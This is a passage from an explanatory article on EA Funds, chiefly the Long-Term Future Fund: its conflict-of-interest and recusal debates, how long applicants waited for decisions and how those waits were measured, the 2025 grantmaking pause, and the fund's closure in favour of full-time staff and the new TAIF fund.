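Ozzie Gooen, who later became a guest manager, was surprised that the draft treated recusal as a last resort. Gooen thought friendships would be less awkward if the person who knew the applicant didn't make the decision. Habryka replied that usually only one or two managers understood a project well enough to judge it, and those managers were also the most likely to have a conflict of interest. The fund could spend no more than about an hour of the whole team's time on a grant. If the expert withdrew, the others would either reject a good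 project or approve it only because they trusted the expert's opinion.

Another reader, Larks, thought other managers should do the research themselves. If the conflicted manager still effectively made the decision, recusal would have achieved nothing.

Jonas Vollmer joined the discussion in May, two months before he took charge of EA Funds. He saw little downside to recusal, because the recused manager could still pass on information and the others would have to investigate more carefully. Habryka doubted that a loosely connected, part-time committee could get the necessary information out of a recused colleague, and said he had never seen a group manage it well.

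Habryka's argument is strongest for small grants in specialised fields, where a second investigation could take more time than the grant justifies. But following it means the committee provides the least independent judgement where bias is most likely. Figures on how many grants failed because of a recusal would help settle the disagreement, but nobody seems to have published any.

Some readers objected only to the draft's wording. They feared that its mentions of drug use and "metamours" (a partner's other partners) would put donors off. Habryka wanted to be specific because more than half of the clearest abuses of power he had seen arose from romantic relationships, and vaguer policies had failed to address those relationships.

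### The beta policy

In January 2022, Vollmer posted a beta version of a conflict-of-interest policy for all the funds. It was closer to his position than to Habryka's. Any relationship that could seriously bias a manager, or appear to, counted as a conflict. Managers had to tell the fund chair that they had a conflict, but not necessarily what kind, and chairs had to tell the head of EA Funds.

By default, the manager then withdrew from the discussion and the vote, and gave up access to the evaluation document without reading it. Colleagues could still ask the manager for information, as they would any referee. If the applicant was the manager's partner or best friend, the others voted in the evaluation document instead of the usual database, presumably so that the manager could not see the scores.

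| Relationship to the applicant | LTFF practice, 2019 | LTFF draft, 2020 | Beta policy, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current partner | Withdrawal expected | Recusal | Recusal by default, with a separate vote |
| Housemate | Outside opinions sought | Public disclosure if the manager votes | Recusal by default |
| Close friend | Mention in the write-up | Disclosure | Recusal by default |
| Close colleague or collaborator | Mention in the write-up | Disclosure | Recusal by default |

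EA Funds made an exception for grants that nobody else could judge. It would first try to send the application to another good grantmaker. If that was difficult, it preferred an evaluation by someone with a conflict of interest to a much worse evaluation or none at all. The chair and the head of EA Funds had to discuss the case carefully and consider further precautions.

In Vollmer's example, an AI safety researcher shares a house with the only fund manager who knows the research area, and other grantmakers in the field are too busy or have poor judgement. EA Funds would discuss the conflict, perhaps involve its trustees, and then might make the grant anyway. Habryka had worried about this situation, and the policy resolved it much as he would have.

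Penalties for breaking the rules ranged from advice to be more careful, to a formal warning, to removal from the fund and return of the grant money. Managers did not have to disclose conflicts or recusals in public reports. That protects their privacy and the applicants', but donors cannot tell how often a fund used the exception. The 2020 draft would have let managers vote despite conflicts more often, but it would also have shown donors more of those conflicts.

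EA Funds does not appear to have published a final version of its conflict-of-interest policy. After succeeding Vollmer in 2022, Parikh said that the beta was still the latest version and that he intended to publish a polished one, but could not say when. Managers still had to use judgement in applying the beta. Zhang, who had at first withdrawn over even small conflicts, now always withdrew for romantic relationships, very probably for housemates and colleagues, and probably for close friends. Parikh thought this was consistent with the policy. He and the chairs often advised managers to carry on as usual, or to join the discussion but not vote, which is looser than the written default.

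A commenter objected that grantmakers should not have to make these choices themselves, and wanted a detailed, preferably public policy. *COI policies for grantmakers*, written in July 2023, likewise recommends telling applicants the rules so they can recognise a breach. It also recommends that grantmakers not date people they have funded, at least until some time has passed and their roles have changed. Vollmer's beta did not cover relationships that begin after a grant.

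### When the conflict involves a whole organisation

Since the merger, there has been a risk that grantmakers employed by CEA will favour its projects over competing ones. The "own organization" rule does little to address this, because it stops managers from supporting a grant to their employer but not from rejecting a competitor's application. However, Habryka's 2020 draft included competition between organisations among the reasons to consider disclosure, and *COI policies for grantmakers* lists running a competing project as a possible conflict.

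Recusal also works badly when everyone has the same employer. A CEA employee who steps aside may have to hand the application to another CEA employee. The director of EA Funds, who would normally consider difficult cases, also works for CEA. The fund could leave such decisions to part-time managers with other jobs or send the application to an outside grantmaker.

Caleb and colleagues did not commit to either when they announced the merger. They said their goal was to make the world better, not to protect CEA's programmes, and that they welcomed feedback and other good grantmakers. Those intentions are sensible, but they don't give a rejected competitor a way to get an independent decision.

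The LTFF's closure created a different conflict of interest. Its managers planned to distribute up to about $2.8 million of its remaining money, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka had just started while still an LTFF manager. Evaluators on the platform rank projects, funders choose whose rankings to follow, and funders who want to support the same project share the cost. Habryka and Parikh both planned to take part in the first round.

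Parikh argued that this way, where the money went still depended partly on the judgement of the people LTFF donors had trusted. The platform could also fund individuals and for-profit companies, and had already imported most of the LTFF applications whose applicants allowed it.

Lightcone Commons normally adds a 3% platform fee and a 2% fee for evaluators. It waived both for the LTFF to avoid any perception of a conflict of interest. On $2.8 million, they would have come to $140,000.

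A commenter on EA Funds' announcement called the waiver a good move but thought the greater risk was bias in who receives the grants. In such a small field, many recipients would probably be friends or former colleagues of people at the LTFF or Lightcone. The commenter thought these conflicts were inevitable, but acceptable as long as everyone recognised them.

The waiver also leaves Habryka with an interest in the platform's success, because a larger first round could help attract other funders. EA Funds did not say whether he had withdrawn from the decision to use the platform. But funders on Lightcone Commons can read most evaluations and question them before committing money, so a biased recommendation may face more scrutiny there than at the LTFF in 2023. In at least some rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose method Lightcone Commons uses, evaluators voted on declared conflicts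 and could not fund an organisation with which they had a conflict. Lightcone Commons does not seem to have announced a similar rule.

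## How long do applicants wait, and why has EA Funds turned to full-time staff?

A typical applicant to the LTFF or the EAIF has waited roughly a month for a decision, and a few have waited many months. These turnaround times run from submission to decision, so they exclude any wait for payment.

### What EA Funds advertised

Until mid-2021 the funds took applications in three rounds a year. According to *Apply to EA Funds now* (February 2021), applicants would get a decision about four weeks after each deadline. But someone who missed the March deadline by a day had to wait for the June one and could expect a decision by 9 July, four months later. The LTFF and the EAIF could decide urgent applications sooner.

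That summer Jonas Vollmer announced in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)* that the two funds would switch to rolling applications, which people can submit at any time. The AWF kept its rounds, and EA Funds set its decision dates about six weeks after each deadline. The advertised times then changed repeatedly:

| Date | Fund | Advertised time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
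| Mid-2021 | LTFF and EAIF | Most within 21 days, all within 42 |
| Mid-2023 | LTFF | Typically four weeks, at most eight |
| Early 2024 | AWF, EAIF and LTFF | Aim of three weeks for most and two months for all, with a warning that the funds were missing it |
| August 2025 | All funds | "Usually granted within 21 days" |
| August 2026 | TAIF | No figure |

The 21-day claim of 2025 stood on the same EA Funds web page as a notice asking individuals to allow extra time.

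After a decision, applicants still had to wait for the money. In 2021 EA Funds expected due diligence to take a week and payment to take up to 31 days, because it paid grants in monthly batches. Together these steps typically took three and a half weeks, so an applicant who got a decision in 21 days would have the money about six and a half weeks after applying. EA Funds could pay urgent grants within days.

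### What the funds measured

From January 2022 to April 2023, the LTFF's median turnaround time was 29 days, so the fund missed its 2021 aim of deciding on most applications within 21 days. Its mean turnaround time across all years was 54 days.

A few very slow decisions can produce a gap like this. Suppose a fund decides nine applications in 29 days each and one more in 279 days. The median is 29 days, but the mean is (9 × 29 + 279) ÷ 10 = 54 days. No applicant waited close to 54 days, but the high mean shows that someone waited a very long time.

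Later in 2023, Linchuan Zhang put the LTFF's median wait at about a month and its mean at about two months, and called this "obviously very bad". The fund was then advertising a maximum wait of eight weeks, but some applicants must have waited longer. With a median of about 30 days and no wait over 56 days, the mean could not have been above about 43 days.

In March 2024 Caleb Parikh published newer figures for all the funds combined. They look much better, but he grouped applications by how recently they were submitted and included those still waiting for a decision. The last column below shows what the mean would be if applications arrived at a steady rate, EA Funds decided none of them, and the mean were taken over their waits so far.

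| Submitted in the last | Median | Mean | Mean if the funds had decided nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 14 days | 15 days |
| 60 days | 20 days | 23 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 20 days | 25 days | 45 days |

The 30-day figures are almost useless, because funds that had stopped work altogether would have had about the same figures. The 90-day figures are more informative, but they leave out every wait of more than 90 days. Parikh said that counting only closed applications, or only open ones, generally changed the results by no more than 10 days, but 10 days is a large change to a mean of 14.

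He also counted an application as closed on the day the applicant withdrew it. A reader objected that someone who gives up waiting never receives a decision. Parikh thought that withdrawals were too rare to matter much and that slowness caused at most 5% of them.

Another reader suggested using only applications at least three months old, giving several percentiles, and reporting the share still undecided. Parikh thought this reasonable. EA Funds does not appear to have published such figures since.

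The evidence for 2025 is weaker. In February, an LTFF manager commented under *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round (closing on Saturday)* (2025) that they had the impression the EAIF was replying in much less than eight weeks. That spring, an EAIF manager replying to a reader of *Update EAIF is now more funding constrained* guessed that the median wait was around four weeks, but had not looked it up. Neither the EAIF nor the AWF seems to have published measured turnaround times for 2025 or 2026.

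### An applicant who waited almost five months

Parikh released the 2024 figures in response to a complaint from a psychotherapist who had asked the EAIF to fund free therapy for people in the effective altruism movement. The therapist applied on 20 October 2023 and gave 24 November as a hard deadline. The automatic reply said to expect a decision before then, so the therapist stopped taking new clients.

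The deadline passed without an answer. On 5 December Parikh apologised and said an update would come within days, and on 18 December he said he expected to decide that week. On 30 January he wrote that the fund was interested in making the grant on different terms, subject to legal review. The therapist took this as a yes and made promises to other people. On 23 February Parikh was still consulting lawyers and offered an update within two weeks. None had come by 8 March. The therapist, who had by then sent 35 emails to three fund managers, decided that day to publish the story.

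By then the application was 140 days old, so Parikh's figures, which went back only 90 days, did not include it.

Parikh apologised for the poor communication. He explained that the fund had rejected the original request in January, because he did not think it could show the public benefit that charity law requires, and that the lawyers were considering an alternative version. He said he had generally given estimates, not promises, but accepted that he should have made the difference clear. At least one of his emails reads as a promise. Some commenters thought the therapist should not have relied on an expression of interest. That is fair, but a prompt reply to any of the emails asking what to do next would have corrected the mistake.

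Tom Barnes, the primary investigator, also apologised. He made his initial decision only on 20 November, four days before the deadline. The EAIF had gone from five part-time managers in the summer of 2023 to three, and then to Barnes and Parikh, who was acting chair. Barnes thought it unlikely that the fund had more than a quarter of a full-time job's worth of staff time over those three months, or about ten hours a week.

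Several other applicants described delays or poor communication, including one who had waited four months for the LTFF. People with complaints are more likely to comment on such a post, so their number is weak evidence of how common long waits were. Ratings on EA Funds' anonymous feedback form were much more positive, averaging 4.67 out of 5 for the process overall, 4.58 for processing time, 4.3 for evaluation time and 4.7 for communication with evaluators. But Parikh did not know what share of applicants had filled in the form. He also said that missed emails and misunderstandings accounted for most of the bad experiences, and that a few extremely slow cases made the general experience much worse.

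EA Funds may still be fast for a grantmaker. One experienced fundraiser guessed that traditional foundations take three to six months on average, and that replying in two months is faster than about 80% of them. Critics mostly objected that the funds missed their own targets. Applicants who expect to wait six months can keep a job or apply elsewhere in the meantime, but those who expect an answer in three weeks may not. Zhang and Parikh disagreed about how badly the LTFF was doing, but both thought it should set more accurate expectations.

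### The 2025 pause

The merger with CEA also delayed grants. From 1 June to 31 July 2025, EA Funds stopped processing new grant recommendations while CEA prepared to leave Effective Ventures. According to *EA Funds' Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June − 31 July*, fund managers could continue to evaluate applications, but due diligence and payments stopped. EA Funds would not process anything submitted after 9 May until at least 1 August, so someone who applied on 10 May would wait at least 83 days for legal checks to start.

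EA Funds announced these dates in advance and said managers would try to finish urgent and promising applications before June. The delay lasted longer for individuals because the LTFF and the EAIF put registered charities first when they resumed.

The AWF worked on its strategy during the pause and restarted in August. EA Funds' *July to December 2025* (2026) reports that the AWF approved $2.48 million in those six months and paid out $0.94 million. It therefore had not paid out much of the approved money by the end of the year.

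### Why decisions were slow

Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF until 2023, took a fair share of the blame for its delays. She thought the fund's structure could not handle its workload:

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Amount granted | about $1.3 million | about $9.1 million |

Applications roughly quadrupled, and the number of grants rose almost eightfold. Grants take more work than obvious rejections, so the workload probably grew faster than the number of applications.

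The fund received about 17 applications a week. In spring 2023, its nine managers and guests each worked 3 to 10 hours a week, or about one and a half to five hours per application, and that time also had to cover the team's other work. This might have been enough if they had worked those hours when needed, but managers had other jobs, and nobody formally managed them or could hold them to a schedule. Bergal included herself among the people whose hours the fund could not rely on.

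Rolling applications made this worse, because each application had its own deadline and managers had to work steadily all year, whereas with rounds they could set aside a few busy weeks. Bergal had pushed for the change and still thought it was a big improvement, because the LTFF could make good grants that funders with fixed rounds would have missed.

After FTX collapsed in November 2022, more people applied to the LTFF, money was scarcer, and each decision became harder and more important. Work on the aftermath overwhelmed at least one manager. Zhang added that the fund was holding applications that would have passed its old threshold, in case more donations arrived, and trying to refer them to other funders, both of which took time.

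Bergal became a bottleneck, especially because new managers' work took up much more of her time. The fund therefore slowed down when managers left, even if it replaced all of them.

The LTFF already had automatic deadline reminders, but they evidently did not solve the problem. Zhang thought missing one deadline makes it easier to miss the next. Bergal suggested hiring more managers, appointing a full-time chair, letting senior managers check junior managers' work, returning to rounds, or splitting the money among independent grantmakers. Her successors brought back rounds, and the first closed in February 2025. The date of the next was uncertain, though the manager who advertised the first expected it in the following quarter. Rounds would have made the work easier to plan but taken away some of the flexibility Bergal valued.

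### Full-time staff or part-time experts?

Loïc Watine, the director of EA Funds, concluded within three months of arriving that every fund needs a full-time leader. In spring 2026, he argued on behalf of EA Funds that someone has to develop a strategy, win donors' trust, look for promising projects and explain decisions, and that part-time managers fail to get important things done. He acknowledged that some applicants had "waited too long". He still wanted part-time managers for their expertise and connections to their fields.

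His main evidence is the AWF. In just over a year under a full-time chair, it wrote a three-year strategy and went from raising roughly $3 million a year to $10 million. The appointment plausibly helped, since a full-time chair has more time for donors. But the AWF also hired other people, and by July 2025 it had the equivalent of 3.5 full-time grantmakers, according to *Animal Welfare Fund payout recommendations*. Some of the growth may have come from the extra staff. With only one fund as evidence, we also can't rule out other causes, such as a general rise in donations for animal welfare.

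More importantly, the amount a fund raises does not show how quickly it answers applicants or how good its grants are. The AWF could have tripled its income while taking just as long to answer applicants. Its grants also did not keep pace with its income, partly because of the pause. Between its 2024 annual report and the end of 2025, it recommended 54 grants worth $5.39 million.

The EAIF may have become faster without any full-time managers. According to *Brief updates on EAIF*, most of the fund's managers worked about 5 hours a week after it recruited in 2024, and one worked about 20. If the guesses from early 2025 are right, the fund was then answering most applicants in about a month. This suggests that a fund needs enough staff hours for its workload, and perhaps one person with time to keep applications moving. But the EAIF received fewer applications than the LTFF, so its experience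 is weak evidence about whether part-time staff could run a larger fund.

Parikh defended part-time grantmaking when he closed the LTFF in August 2026. He did not think a lack of time to evaluate applications was the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well on AI safety. He cared more about the field noticing important, underrated ideas and acting on them quickly.

He thinks full-time grantmakers are poorly suited to this because they have less contact with the work than the practitioners the LTFF relied on. They seldom know enough to back an unfashionable idea with conviction, and their existing commitments to the community may make them slow to change their minds.

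This is a reasonable argument about judgement, but Parikh gave no examples of practitioners choosing better grants than full-time staff. The LTFF also had trouble using its experts well, because usually only one manager evaluated each application, and that manager was not necessarily an expert on its subject. A former LTFF manager preferred to hire people with more time and less expertise, because the existing managers had little time or support but a lot of power.

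Parikh and Watine disagree less than this suggests. Parikh accepted that grantmaking within CEA benefits greatly from dedicated staff, particularly for getting through the small grants that the LTFF mostly made, and Watine wants to keep part-time experts. A full-time team that handles deadlines and consults practitioners on difficult cases could get most of the benefits of both, although the practitioners would need to be able to change decisions, not just comment on them.

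### Why the LTFF closed

Parikh gave several other reasons for closing the fund, speaking for himself and not for all the managers:

- Few funders supported AI safety in 2017, but others now run large programmes for technical research, policy and career changes.
- The managers had other work that seemed more valuable, such as Habryka's Lightcone Commons.
- Legal and reputational risks to CEA had limited which grants Parikh would consider.

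He thought CEA's caution was reasonable for CEA, but did not want to work under it. He would have had this reason to leave even if the fund had answered everyone on time.

Zhang wrote in 2023 that people had talked about replacing the LTFF since at least early 2022. Zhang had grown more pessimistic that anyone else would take over its role, and had joined the staff partly to try to fix it.

The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. A quarter of it went to TAIF, which EA Funds said would let TAIF start making grants without raising money first. The LTFF's managers kept control of the rest, and would give some of it directly to existing applicants instead of through Lightcone Commons. Lundin could make recommendations, but the old managers would make the final decisions. Parikh thought this division would also let the fund spend its money without lowering its standards much.

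Applicants who had allowed the LTFF to share their applications did not need to apply again to Lightcone Commons. The LTFF promised to answer everyone with a live application, and said it would tell them directly if it passed their application to TAIF.

### What TAIF has promised

TAIF accepts applications at any time, and EA Funds describes its funding as "fast". Lundin called quick and reliable replies one of the fund's top priorities, since people who cannot get money in time may take a safer job or start a PhD instead. But he declined to give a target until the fund was confident of meeting it, and warned that replies would be slower in the first few months. After years of missed targets, giving no target is probably better for applicants than promising 21 days again, though it makes planning harder for them.

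TAIF could have the same problem the LTFF had. If it received 17 applications a week, as the LTFF did in 2022–23, one person working 40 hours a week would have less than two and a half hours for each, with no time left for fundraising or reports. It may receive fewer, because its scope is narrower and other funders have entered the field. The associate program officer it was recruiting at launch would also help.

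Lundin asked people to judge the fund by its quarterly reports, which should eventually include figures on response times. Reports were among the first things the older funds cut back or delayed when they got busy. Bergal stopped requiring detailed reports at the LTFF because evaluating applications took up all the managers' time, and in late 2025 Besceli changed the expected wait for an EAIF update from "weeks" to "months".

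Donors also have no outside assessment of TAIF yet. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page says the organisation relied on the LTFF for its recommendations after evaluating it in 2023, but does not extend that conclusion to TAIF, which has new managers and a somewhat different remit. TAIF does not appear to have published its first quarterly report by early December 2026.
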